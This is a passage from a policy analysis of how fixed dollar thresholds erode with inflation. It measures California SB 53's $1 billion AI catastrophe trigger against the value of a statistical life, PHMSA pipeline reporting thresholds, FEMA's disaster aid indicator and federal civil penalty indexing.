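| 2035 | $20.0 million | $1.00 billion | 50 |
| 2045 | $28.3 million | $1.41 billion | 35 |

HHS's figures give the same year. Its central value for 2035 is $15.6 million in 2025 dollars, which ten years of 2.5% inflation would raise to $20.0 million.

SB 53 now requires, roughly, that a property loss be worth more than fifty lives before it counts as a catastrophe. The legislature may have wanted this, and it never said that the two triggers should be equal in value. After 2035, with the law unchanged, a purely financial loss could qualify at an amount smaller than the one federal analysts would assign to fifty deaths. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 used a rate of $10 million per person, which was already below DOT's VSL, since the VSL passed $10 million in 2017.

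The date when the amounts would meet is sensitive to the growth rate. It would be 2038 at the pace of 2012 to 2019, 2033 at the pace since 2019, and 2048 if median earnings kept growing by only 1.5% a year.

The date is even more sensitive to the starting value. At HHS's high estimate of $21.5 million per life, fifty lives already come to $1.08 billion. At the low estimate of $6.6 million, they come to $330 million and, with 3.5% growth, would not reach $1 billion until the late 2050s. The year 2035 is a reasonable central estimate, but the research behind the VSL is too uncertain to treat it as a forecast.

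Serious injuries also count toward the 50. DOT values preventing a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on a medical severity scale, at 0.105 of a VSL. SB 53 doesn't refer to this scale, but if its serious injuries were at that level, 10 deaths and 40 injuries would be equivalent to 14.2 deaths, or $202 million. Fifty injuries and no deaths would come to $75 million. Even if the VSL grew 3.5% a year, the value of 10 deaths and 40 injuries would not reach $1 billion until the early 2070s.

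### Choices behind the formula

Applying the formula requires judgment about the elasticity, the starting value and the timing of updates, and DOT has changed its position on all three.

From 2008 until 2013 the Department of Transportation used an income elasticity of 0.55, the middle of a range that the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy had estimated in 2003. Later studies estimated 1.32 to 1.6. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) adopted 1.0 as a compromise between the old figure and the new ones. Caution was reasonable because the studies mostly compared richer and poorer workers at one time, and it isn't clear that a whole population responds in the same way as its income grows. More recent evidence has not settled the matter, since *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and slightly more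 than 1.0 for other countries.

So far this disagreement has had little effect on the VSL, because real earnings have grown slowly. Starting from HHS's central value of $9.0 million in 2013, an elasticity of 0.55 gives about $13.2 million for 2025, compared with $14.0 million at 1.0 and $14.7 million at 1.44. The choice of elasticity would matter far more if real incomes grew quickly.

The starting value has mattered more. For its 2013 guidance, DOT identified 15 wage studies that used an improved count of workplace deaths and averaged the nine it considered usable, whose estimates ranged from about $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars. It excluded two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Updating the nine estimates by the growth of DOT's series gives a 2025 range of $11.1 million to $19.9 million, and the top of that range is almost exactly SB 53's implied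 rate.

DOT's earlier record shows that indexing helps little when the base value is wrong. The department set its first standard value at $2.5 million in 1993 and adjusted it only for inflation, using the GDP deflator, which brought it to $3.0 million by 2002. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2011) attached the 2008 guidance that replaced this value. In that guidance, officials called the old value seriously out of date and acknowledged that their method had pushed the VSL downward over time because it used the wrong price index and ignored real income growth.

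The new value in 2008 was $5.8 million. DOT raised it to $6.0 million in 2009, published no revision in 2010, when the value would not have changed, and raised it to $6.2 million in 2011. The 2013 guidance raised it to $9.1 million. Of the $6.6 million increase between 1993 and 2013, $5.7 million came in 2008 and 2013, when officials went back to the research, although part of the 2008 increase made up for inflation since 2001. Adjusting the original $2.5 million by the deflator alone would give about $5 million today.

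Since 2021, the Department of Transportation (DOT) has not had to rewrite its guidance to update the value of a statistical life (VSL) each year. Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, removed the dollar values for years after 2012 and told analysts to apply the formula themselves. DOT still circulates the new figure, and other calculations use it. For example, FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) lists DOT's yearly VSL among the inputs for estimating the cost of truck and bus crashes.

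Each new value is calculated from the 2012 figure rather than the previous year's, so a late update makes up for all the missed years at once. In its *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*, the Institute for Safer Trucking, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2021 increase to $11.6 million but complained that the value had not risen for several years.

EPA still uses an older default value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. That value comes from 26 studies EPA had collected by 1997, 21 of them on wages and risk. From 2004 the agency's air office used a lower value, equivalent to $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, without submitting it for scientific review. EPA later returned to the older value until it could have a new one reviewed. In 2011 its outside science advisers finished reviewing a plan for new estimates, but in January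 2026 EPA still described the new guidance as under development.

Inflation alone would bring EPA's default value to about $11.8 million in 2025, and the agency also adjusts for income growth in its analyses. The amount is in today's dollars, but the evidence behind it is about thirty years old.

### Discounting the lives of the future

A rule may cost companies money now and prevent deaths decades later. To compare the two, HHS raises the VSL by 1.117% a year, because people will pay more for safety as they get richer, and discounts future benefits by 3% or 7% a year.

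In HHS's calculations, a death prevented in 2076 has a VSL of $14.1 million × 1.01117⁵⁰ = $24.6 million, in 2025 dollars. Discounted over 50 years, that is $5.6 million at 3% and about $830,000 at 7%, which are 60% and 94% less than the value of preventing a death in 2026.

Critics argue that agencies raise the VSL too slowly relative to their discount rates. One justification for discounting is that people in the future will be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. But being richer should also make them willing to pay more to stay alive. The two effects could cancel, and a life saved in fifty years would then count as much as one saved today. Because the discount is much larger than the increase in the VSL, the method favors rules with quick benefits over rules with slower ones, such as limits on greenhouse gases.

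The argument is strong against discounting justified by growing wealth. It is weaker when the discount rate represents the return on other investments, because money a company doesn't spend on compliance today could grow and pay for more safety later.

Discounting doesn't affect the comparison with SB 53, because the lives and dollars being compared fall in the same year. The date when the VSL reaches $20 million would change only if agencies responded to the criticism by raising the VSL faster. With real growth of 3% a year and inflation of 2.5%, DOT's value would reach $20 million in about 2031.

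### An updated number that agencies don't have to use

Unlike a dollar threshold in a statute, the VSL is not legally binding. Robinson and colleagues' guidance for HHS states that it does not bind the department and that analysts may take another approach if it satisfies the relevant laws and executive orders. Two decisions in early 2026 showed how much agencies can change without altering the yearly formula.

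In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys, furniture and other household goods, adopted guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18. The higher value, about $26 million, was for sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24 in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and went back to a single value for all ages, adjusted for inflation and other economic factors.

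The commission gave several reasons. No other agency doubled the value for children, and the value would have dropped by half on a person's 18th birthday. The four surveys used as evidence covered deaths from illness, not from products, and half were conducted outside the United States. The commission also worried that courts might strike down rules that relied on the guidance, and that the higher value made it appear to be inflating benefits to justify regulation.

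These objections to a flat doubling are reasonable, but they don't show that parents value a child's safety no more than their own. The decision changed the number more than many years of indexing did. The deaths of fifty children would come to $1.3 billion at $26 million each, which is above SB 53's $1 billion trigger, but only $650 million at half that value.

EPA went further in January, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, the tiny specks in soot and smoke. It made the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on turbines that burn fossil fuels. EPA kept its VSL the same but no longer applied it to deaths from these pollutants. The change holds "for now", according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). EPA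 said it would keep estimating emissions and would return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modeling.

EPA mainly argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, replied in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA had published uncertainty ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, and that scientific review panels had repeatedly supported its methods. The institute also noted that the turbine analysis had only six lines on the uncertainty of the costs, which EPA still counted in dollars. The reply is convincing, because uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a wide range, and leaving the benefit out gives the same total as valuing it at zero.

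EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, responded to the criticism by saying the agency would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* pointed out that the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits. Viscusi, whose research underlies much of the federal practice, told Planet Detroit that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

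When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants will increase air pollution and so forfeit about $780 billion in benefits, on top of climate-related losses.

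## Pipeline accident reports: a death or a dollar amount, with the dollar amount indexed since 2021

A US pipeline operator must report a gas release to the federal government if someone dies or needs to be hospitalized, or if property damage reaches a set amount. Any one of these is enough, as either trigger is under SB 53. The dollar threshold was $50,000 from 1984 until early 2021, when it rose to $122,000 to make up for past inflation. A formula now adjusts it every July.

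The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the Department of Transportation (DOT) agency that regulates pipelines, also oversees lines that carry oil, fuel and other hazardous liquids. The dollar trigger for reporting accidents on those lines was also $50,000. PHMSA has been trying to index it since 2020 but has not succeeded.

### What a gas company must report

The current definition of an incident, in *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* on eCFR, an online copy of the federal rules, also includes an unintentional loss of three million cubic feet of gas and any event that the company considers significant. The company must telephone the National Response Center, the government's hotline for spills and leaks, within an hour of confirming an incident. It must also submit a detailed written report within 30 days.

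The volume trigger, three million cubic feet of gas, needs no index because it does not depend on prices. The damage total excludes the value of the lost gas, so wide swings in gas prices do not affect it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the reporting rules for not adjusting to the changing cost of released gas, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Updates to Pipeline and Liquefied Natural Gas Reporting Requirements* (2010).

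### From $50,000 to $149,700

PHMSA calculated that $50,000 in 1984 was equivalent to $122,000 in 2019. The threshold, still fixed at $50,000, had therefore lost 59% of its purchasing power, although inflation averaged only about 2.6% a year.

PHMSA (2021) raised the sum to $122,000, a catch-up adjustment that made good the years without an update. The same rule added a formula for later years:

Tᵣ = Tₚ × (CPIᵣ / CPIₚ)

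Tᵣ is the new threshold and Tₚ the previous one. CPIᵣ is the average CPI-U for the most recent complete calendar year, and CPIₚ is the average for the year on which PHMSA based the previous threshold. PHMSA's *Gas Property Damage Reporting Threshold* (2025), a one-page notice, works through the calculation for July 2025:

$145,400 × (313.7 / 304.7) = $149,695

PHMSA rounds this to $149,700. The CPI-U averaged about 322 in 2025 (October has no figure), so the formula gives about $154,000 from July 2026.

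| In force from | Dollar trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $50,000 | |
| March 2021 | $122,000 | 144% |
| July 2022 | $129,300 | 6.0% |
| July 2023 | $139,700 | 8.0% |
| July 2024 | $145,400 | 4.1% |
| July 2025 | $149,700 | 3.0% |

The formula compares the latest index with the index used to set the previous threshold, so each adjustment includes inflation from any skipped years. PHMSA made no adjustment in July 2021, and the 2022 increase covered inflation from 2019 to 2021. The threshold still lags behind prices. The July 2025 amount reflects average prices in 2024 and applied until June 2026, so it was one to two years out of date while it was in force. At 3% inflation, the threshold is therefore 3% to 6% too low, which is small compared with the 59% that accumulated during the freeze.

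### Why $149,700 is not the price of a life

The casualty trigger has stayed at one person, so the implied exchange rate per person equals the dollar trigger, which was $50,000 before 2021, $122,000 after the catch-up adjustment and $149,700 from July 2025. DOT's value of a statistical life for 2025, $14.2 million, is about 95 times the July 2025 figure.

That gap doesn't mean PHMSA undervalues lives, because every release that kills someone is reportable, however little property it damages. The $149,700 damage trigger matters only when nobody has died or been hospitalized. PHMSA also couldn't have shown that it values life more highly by lowering the casualty trigger, which is already one person.

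The implied exchange rate is more informative for SB 53, where the legislature had to choose how many casualties were enough.

### How many reports inflation added

Before changing the gas rule, PHMSA (2020) reviewed past incident reports and found that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reportable incidents by about a quarter, and the number reportable only because of property damage by almost half. Keeping the threshold fixed had therefore raised the total about a third above what an indexed threshold would have produced (1 / 0.75 = 1.33).

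These figures give a rough test of how incident counts respond to a falling threshold. If halving a threshold doubled the number of incidents above it, raising the gas threshold from $50,000 to $122,000 would have removed 59% of the damage-only incidents, a little more than the actual figure of almost half. Individual companies can differ greatly from the average. Southwest, a gas company, found that only 9% of the incidents it had reported since 2010 solely because of damage would have reached $122,000.

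The same freeze hardly mattered for liquid pipelines. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Regulatory Reform for Hazardous Liquid Pipelines* (2020) estimated that raising their trigger from $50,000 to $118,000 would eliminate about a third of damage-only accident reports but only about 1% of all reports. Companies generally have to report any liquid spill of five gallons or more, so few accidents are reportable only because of the dollar trigger.

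Under SB 53, most incidents that qualify through property damage alone would be cyberattacks and thefts that injure nobody. If such incidents are common, the gas figures are the better guide to the effects of threshold drift.

### The case against raising the gas threshold

Pipeline companies and their trade associations supported the 2021 change. They argued that the frozen threshold distorted the industry's safety record, because people often judge the industry by its number of reportable incidents. TC Energy, a pipeline company, asked for a threshold of $250,000, which it said would better match the cost of repairs after minor incidents. PHMSA refused because the company had not shown that this figure applied across the industry. The agency had also considered dropping the dollar trigger, but that would have eliminated about half of all gas incident reports.

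The Pipeline Safety Trust, a safety advocacy group, opposed any increase. It argued that PHMSA can only regulate problems it knows about, and that fewer reports would save companies very little while making pipelines look safer than they were. It also objected that changing the definition would disrupt trend analysis. PHMSA's advisory committee, with members from government, industry and the public, voted 11 to 2 for the increase.

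PHMSA had the better argument about trends. With a fixed threshold, inflation makes smaller incidents reportable each year, so the count can rise even if pipelines are no more dangerous. For its long-run statistics, the agency already used a separate category of "significant" incidents, which involve deaths, injuries or at least $50,000 in costs measured in 1984 dollars.

The objection about lost information is stronger. In 2020 PHMSA itself asked whether the lower real threshold was useful, since serious incidents had become rarer and minor ones might reveal risks early. But if $20,500 in 1984 dollars was a better threshold than $50,000, the agency could have adopted that amount and indexed it. Leaving the threshold at $50,000 would have kept lowering its real value as prices rose, whether or not the extra reports were useful.

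The association of state pipeline regulators suggested wording the rule as "$50,000 or more as measured in 1984 dollars adjusted for inflation". This would have kept the original amount visible and avoided any need to amend the text. PHMSA instead chose to state the 2021 amount in the rule and post later amounts on its website.

### Liquid pipelines and a rule that failed

PHMSA never completed its 2020 proposal for liquid pipelines, so from 2021 the two kinds of pipeline had different dollar triggers. In July 2025 the agency tried a direct final rule, which takes effect without an earlier proposal unless someone submits an adverse comment. The rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2025), would have raised the liquid trigger to $149,700 that October and added the yearly formula.

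The rule drew four comments. The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund objected to the procedure and to the loss of safety data. The American Petroleum Institute, the Liquid Energy Pipeline Association and the pipeline company Enbridge pointed out that the rule raised the damage threshold for written reports but, through a drafting mistake, left the one for telephone notifications at $50,000. A company with $100,000 in damage and no other trigger would have had to report the accident by phone immediately but would not have had to file a written report. The same mismatch could arise in SB 53 if only one of the two definitions that contain the $1 billion figure were changed.

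PHMSA (2025) withdrew the rule on October 2. On April 24, 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) corrected the mistake and proposed $149,700 again through the ordinary procedure, with comments due by June 23. The federal rules still had the old gas definition on August 6, so the change had not yet taken effect. Until it does, the liquid trigger remains at $50,000, which buys about a third of what it did in 1984.

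The $149,700 also depends on the choice of base year. PHMSA counted inflation from 1984 so that gas and liquid pipelines would have the same threshold, although it did not adopt the $50,000 threshold for liquid pipelines until 1994. Counting from 1994 would give about $106,000 at 2024 prices. A catch-up adjustment therefore involves judging when the original amount was right.

### A narrower definition of damage

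The 2026 proposal would also change which costs count as damage. Gas and liquid pipeline companies would leave out the cost of permits and of removing and replacing other people's property that the leak did not damage, such as the pavement above a pipe. Liquid pipeline companies would also leave out the value of the lost product, which gas companies already leave out.

Suppose a gas leak under a city street causes $80,000 in damage, and the company spends another $90,000 on permits and on digging up and replacing the pavement. If both amounts count, the total is $170,000 and the leak is reportable. The new definition counts only the $80,000 in damage, which is little more than half the threshold.

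The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the higher threshold and the narrower definition would reduce the number of accident reports, which would leave PHMSA and the public with less safety data, make trends harder to spot and weaken oversight. The Trust added that the existing criteria already excluded many large and potentially dangerous events.

PHMSA replied that fires, explosions, deaths, hospital stays and spills of five gallons or more would remain reportable. It considers accidents that meet none of those criteria and cause between $50,000 and $149,700 in damage to be the least serious of those reported to it. The agency also noted that companies report the volume of each spill, so anyone can estimate the value of the lost product from published prices.

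The reply is convincing for liquid pipelines. PHMSA expects to lose about five of more than 370 accident reports a year, and the average spill in those cases was under four gallons. The savings are also small, at $5,235 a year for the whole industry. These estimates don't cover gas, where the narrower definition could matter more because local gas lines run under pavement more often. The safety groups' concern is therefore more justified for gas, and the dispute there is about what counts as damage, not about inflation.

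### Consumer prices or construction prices

On the same day in April 2026, PHMSA proposed to index another set of thresholds to a different measure. Companies must notify the agency 60 days before construction work costing $10 million or more on a pipeline facility, a threshold that dates from 2010. The American Gas Association and the American Public Gas Association had complained that even a minor upgrade in New York City could now exceed that amount. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), the proposal on construction notices, would raise the threshold to $20 million and then adjust it every year by the producer price index for construction materials, which tracks the prices their sellers receive.

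PHMSA compared four construction indexes. The table shows the original $10 million adjusted by each of them and by the CPI-U, which rose about 48% from 2010 to 2025.

| Index | Rise since 2010 | $10 million becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices (CPI-U) | 48% | $14.8 million |
| Producer prices, construction materials | 74% | $17.4 million |
| Producer prices, new nonresidential buildings | 83% | $18.3 million |
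| Mortenson Construction Cost Index | 105% | $20.5 million |
| National Highway Construction Cost Index | 124% | $22.4 million |

The proposed $20 million is higher than the amount given by the index PHMSA chose for future adjustments. The agency appears to have picked a round number within the range given by the four indexes, then chosen the slowest-rising index for later years. Part of the draft's text for gas pipelines instead gave $15 million. A correction in May changed this to $20 million, according to PolicyRisk's *DOT Corrects Pipeline Cost Notification Thresholds for Inflation Adjustment* (2026).

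PHMSA would keep the CPI-U for accident reports, although much of the damage in a pipeline accident is repair work, and the cost of repairs depends on construction prices. TC Energy had made a similar point when it asked for a $250,000 threshold. The advantage of the CPI-U is continuity with the agency's existing statistics, but if repair costs keep rising faster than consumer prices, smaller and smaller accidents will still become reportable.

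The choice of index would matter just as much for a catastrophe threshold. Over the same 15 years, a $1 billion trigger would have risen to $1.48 billion if indexed to consumer prices, $1.74 billion if indexed to construction materials and $2.24 billion if indexed to highway construction. A construction index would suit an attack that wrecks power stations and buildings, but it has little to do with the cost of restoring data or replacing money stolen from bank accounts.

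## Federal disaster aid: what thirteen years without adjustment did

PHMSA corrected its gas threshold for past inflation before indexing it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs federal disaster relief, kept a threshold at $1 per state resident from 1986 to 1999 and then began indexing it without such a correction. The threshold has therefore never recovered the purchasing power it lost in those thirteen years.

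FEMA uses a damage threshold to advise the President on when the federal government should pay for repairs after a storm, flood or earthquake. As inflation eroded the threshold, states got more money, so they had a reason to defend the low figure. In an AI law, an eroded damage threshold instead gives companies more duties.

### A dollar for every resident

A state's governor can ask the President to declare a major disaster. A declaration can make the state eligible for the Public Assistance program, which typically pays 75% of the cost of clearing debris and repairing roads, water systems and other public facilities. The Stafford Act, which authorizes the program, reserves this help for disasters beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments.

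To judge whether a disaster meets that test, FEMA compares the estimated cost with a set amount per resident, called the per capita indicator:

State's threshold = per capita indicator × state population at the last census

FEMA's *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020) gives the example of a state with 1.5 million people. At the 2019 indicator of $1.50, its threshold was $2.25 million.

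The indicator is not formally a cutoff. FEMA also considers factors such as insurance and other recent disasters, and the President can ignore its advice. The Stafford Act forbids denying aid to an area solely because of an arithmetic formula. In practice, though, the indicator strongly influences decisions. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012) checked 246 declarations from fiscal years 2008 to 2011 and found that the damage estimate reached the indicator in 244 of them. Only seven requests above the indicator failed. FEMA's own count for 2005 to 2014 shows a weaker link, with just over 80% of declared disasters above the indicator.

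FEMA multiplies the indicator by a state's population, so the state's threshold rises as its population grows. Since 1999 the threshold has also risen with prices, but it is still not adjusted for growth in income per person.

### Indexing that started late

FEMA began using the $1 figure informally in 1986. It considered $1 per resident a reasonable sum for a state to spend on a disaster, and based the amount on average personal income, which was about $11,700 in 1983, the latest year available. By 2012, FEMA officials could not explain to GAO how the agency had derived $1 from that income figure.

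Consumer prices rose by 51% between April 1986 and January 1999, reducing the value of $1 to 66 cents in 1986 money. In 1998, FEMA considered raising its $1 indicator to $1.51 to catch up with inflation, but dropped the idea after hearing from state emergency managers. Its 1999 rule kept the indicator at $1 and required yearly adjustments by the CPI-U from then on.

Starting the index late made the earlier loss permanent:

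Indexed from 1999: $1 × (Pₜ / P₁₉₉₉)

Indexed from 1986: $1 × (Pₜ / P₁₉₈₆)

The first amount divided by the second is P₁₉₈₆ / P₁₉₉₉, or 108.6 / 164.3 = 0.66, regardless of how prices change afterwards. The published figures match this ratio, apart from small differences due to rounding and timing.

| Year | Actual indicator | With inflation since 1986 | Actual as a share of adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
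| 1999 | $1.00 | $1.51 | 66% |
| 2012 | $1.35 | $2.07 | 65% |
| 2019 | $1.50 | $2.32 | 65% |
| Early 2026 | $1.94 | $2.99 | 65% |

The yearly adjustment has kept up with new inflation. When consumer prices rose by 8.3% in a year, FEMA (2022) raised the indicator to $1.77 in a short notice. PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026) lists the latest increase, 3.4%, which raised the indicator to $2.01 in October 2026. But FEMA applies each percentage increase to a base that was a third too low.

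The same would happen to SB 53 if California left its $1 billion threshold unchanged through thirteen years of 2.5% inflation and then indexed it without first raising it to make up for those years. From then on, the threshold would be worth about $725 million in 2025 dollars.

FEMA's 1999 rule also set a minimum of $1 million in damage for any state, reasoning that even the least populous states could cover that much themselves. The rule did not index the minimum, and FEMA has never raised it. If it had kept up with consumer prices, it would be about $2.05 million by October 2026. When the indicator was $1 per resident, the minimum raised the threshold for every state with fewer than a million people. At $2.01, it would do so only for a state with fewer than about 498,000. Wyoming, the least populous state, has more people than that, so the minimum no longer affects any state.

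### Separating inflation from growth

GAO calculated what the indicator would have been if FEMA had adjusted it from the beginning. The indicator was $1.35 in 2012, but would have been $2.07 with full inflation adjustment. If it had followed personal income per person, it would have been $3.57 in 2011.

The years without adjustment account for the difference between $1.35 and $2.07. The difference between $2.07 and $3.57 comes mostly from economic growth. The $3.57 figure is 72% higher than $2.07, but GAO measured income from 1983 and prices from 1986, and prices rose by about 9% in between. Removing that price increase leaves real income growth of nearly 60% per person. Growth therefore eroded the indicator about as much as the missing inflation adjustment did, and the yearly CPI-U updates did not offset that erosion.

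GAO then examined the 508 declarations from fiscal years 2004 to 2011 that had led to Public Assistance. It compared what FEMA had spent or expected to spend on each disaster with what the indicator would have been that year. It used these costs because officials sometimes stop estimating damage once the total reaches the threshold, which makes the initial estimates too low.

About 25% of the declarations (127) would not have met the inflation-adjusted indicator, and about 44% (224) would not have met the one based on personal income. Inflation thus accounts for up to 25 percentage points and growth for another 19. The 25% figure may be somewhat too high, because it appears to include disasters that turned out to cost less than even the actual indicator. But GAO found higher shares, 31% and 49%, among the 144 disasters whose accounts were complete. The inspector general of FEMA's parent department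 found that about a third of damage assessments would have fallen short of an indicator adjusted for inflation since 1983.

The indicator is supposed to measure what a state can afford, so income is a better guide than prices. FEMA's 2020 analysis found that Delaware's threshold had fallen from 0.063% of the state budget in fiscal 1987 to 0.032% in 2018, even though FEMA had been adjusting for inflation for almost two decades. GAO preferred a broader measure than income, total taxable resources, which includes business profits that a state's residents don't receive as income.

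### Failed rulemakings and a proposal for $2.99

GAO had already asked FEMA in 2001 to consider other criteria, but FEMA reviewed its guidelines and changed nothing. *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a different approach that FEMA tried after the 2012 study. In 2016 and again in 2017, FEMA proposed a "disaster deductible", an amount each state would have to cover before the federal government helped pay for permanent rebuilding. A state could have reduced its deductible by buying insurance or spending on protection against future disasters. FEMA withdrew the proposal after objections.

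In 2018 Congress directed FEMA to review its criteria and start a rulemaking. The proposal FEMA published in December 2020 would have added the missing inflation from 1986 to 1999 and then adjusted each state's indicator for its taxable resources. State indicators would have risen by 2% to 149%. The proposal would also have raised the $1 million minimum for past inflation and indexed it. FEMA estimated that these changes would have reduced the number of major disaster declarations with Public Assistance from 2008 to 2017 by 27%. Critics objected that the proposal put some communities at a disadvantage and that states already handled most incidents without federal help. The comment period ran into the next administration, and GAO reported that FEMA had still not issued a final rule as of September 2025.

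In April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, drafted a memo proposing to raise the indicator by 400%, from $1.89 to $9.45. According to the Daily Herald, the higher thresholds would have taken effect by June 1, the start of hurricane season. The increase was far larger than any correction for drift would require. GAO's income method would have produced $9.45 only if personal income had grown by about 7% a year from 2011 to 2025. The proposal would have given states a larger share of the cost than they had in 1986, and FEMA did not adopt it.

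The FEMA Review Council, a panel that President Trump set up in January 2025, returned to the narrower correction, which covers inflation but not income growth. Its final report, approved on May 7, 2026, recommended raising the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* explains that this increase would add the inflation from 1986 to 1999.

FEMA could make this change without Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). Congress is considering a broad disaster aid bill, the FEMA Act, but Baker Donelson's *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* notes that the bill would not reset the threshold. The increase to $2.01 in October was only the ordinary yearly adjustment. On October 20 Hamilton, by then FEMA's administrator, told state officials to prepare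 to handle most disasters themselves and said changes could begin within six months. The administration had not announced any changes, according to Miller's *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (2026), which relayed reporting from Politico.

### Many declarations, little money

The council estimated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen below its higher indicator. The Congressional Research Service checked 76 disasters from 2024 against Hamilton's 400% increase and found that 53 of them, or 70%, would have fallen short.

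These estimates provide another test of the rule of thumb that halving a threshold doubles the number of incidents above it. Under that rule, an indicator 1.53 times as high would exclude 35% of disasters (1 − 1/1.53).

| Change to the indicator | Increase | Excluded under the rule of thumb | Excluded in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inflation adjustment (GAO) | 53% | 35% | 25% |
| Review Council proposal | 54% | 35% | 29% |
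| Personal income (GAO) | 164% | 62% | 44% |
| Hamilton memo | 400% | 80% | 70% |

The rule overstates the effect every time, as it did for gas pipelines. If AI incidents followed the pattern of GAO's inflation estimate, ten years of 2.5% inflation would add about 18% to the number of incidents above a fixed damage threshold, compared with 28% under the rule.

The disasters that qualify only because the threshold was not adjusted are the smallest ones. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* quotes the council's estimate that the excluded 29% represented $1.5 billion, or about $110 million a year. In fiscal 2024, FEMA committed about $33 billion to catastrophic disasters and $5 billion to all others.

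The staff time spent on smaller disasters may matter more. FEMA began the 2017 hurricane season with nearly 30% of its workforce deployed to them, and it had to pull people out of field offices when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck.

### Why states resist a late correction

GAO and FEMA argue that the low indicator has moved costs to the federal government for disasters that states could afford, and that it discourages states from preparing. In a 2015 GAO study of ten states, some said they could manage without dedicated disaster reserves because they generally relied on the federal government to pay most of the cost.

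Nobody voted to shift these costs between 1986 and 1998. In later years the shift was more deliberate, because FEMA had a specific figure that would have made up for the missed adjustments and chose not to use it. The agency had listened mainly to the states that benefited.

States now depend on the lower threshold. *FEMA Chief Tells States* (Williams, 2026) cites an October 2026 FEMA report that found state disaster agencies are typically understaffed and underfunded. Eric Holdeman, a former emergency management director in Washington State, argued that many states could not replace federal disaster money without raising taxes. The National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) warned that a higher threshold could make it harder for smaller and rural communities to qualify.

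Raising the threshold would save the federal government little relative to its budget, but it could cost a single state millions of dollars. GAO calculated that the full inflation adjustment in 2012 would have raised the threshold for a state of five million people from $6.75 million to $10.35 million. If a storm there did $8 million in damage to public property, the federal government would normally pay 75%, or $6 million, under the lower threshold. Under the higher one, the state and its towns would probably pay the whole $8 million.

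This dependence is a good reason not to raise the indicator suddenly, since a state without reserves can't build them up in a year, but it's a weaker reason to leave the indicator where it is. A low threshold gives states little incentive to save, and their lack of savings then becomes the argument for keeping the threshold low. The longer this continues, the more disruptive a correction becomes, even if the indicator's percentage lag behind prices stays the same.

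GAO recommended raising the indicator in steps over several years, and FEMA officials agreed that this would be easier for states. With inflation at 2.5%, raising it from $1.94 to the equivalent of $2.99 would take increases of about 12% a year for five years, or 18% a year for three. Yearly adjustments between 1986 and 1999 would have meant increases averaging 3.3% a year.

Gradual increases would also give states a figure to plan for, unlike Hamilton's October speech. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, had argued in 2025 that if the public should expect less federal help, the government should explain what the new threshold is.

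Decisions on individual requests have meanwhile become stricter without any new threshold. Lieb and Wildeman (2026) counted about 65 approvals and more than two dozen denials from the start of Trump's second term to July 2026, an approval rate of roughly 70%. The rate was 86% in fiscal years 2004 to 2011. They also found that states that had not supported Trump were more likely to be denied. A corrected indicator would apply to every state alike, so the lower approval rate is no substitute for it.

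## Federal civil penalties: a formula that could not run in 2026

FEMA's indicator stayed too low because the agency started indexing from an amount that inflation had already eroded. Federal fines had a similar problem until 2015, when Congress ordered a catch-up adjustment and tied later increases to the CPI-U for October alone. In 2025, a government shutdown meant there was no October index, so the White House cancelled the 2026 adjustment.

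The law covers civil penalties, the fines that federal agencies enforce without a criminal case, so it doesn't apply to state fines such as SB 53's $1 million maximum. But 49 agencies use its formula or could be subject to it, so the formula's failure is a warning for anyone drafting an inflation clause.

### Why early adjustments were small

The *Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act of 1990* found that inflation had weakened the deterrent effect of many fines. It did not raise any of them, and only required the President to report every five years on how much each fine would have to rise. In 1996 Congress required agencies to adjust fines for inflation at least once every four years, but capped the first increase at 10%.

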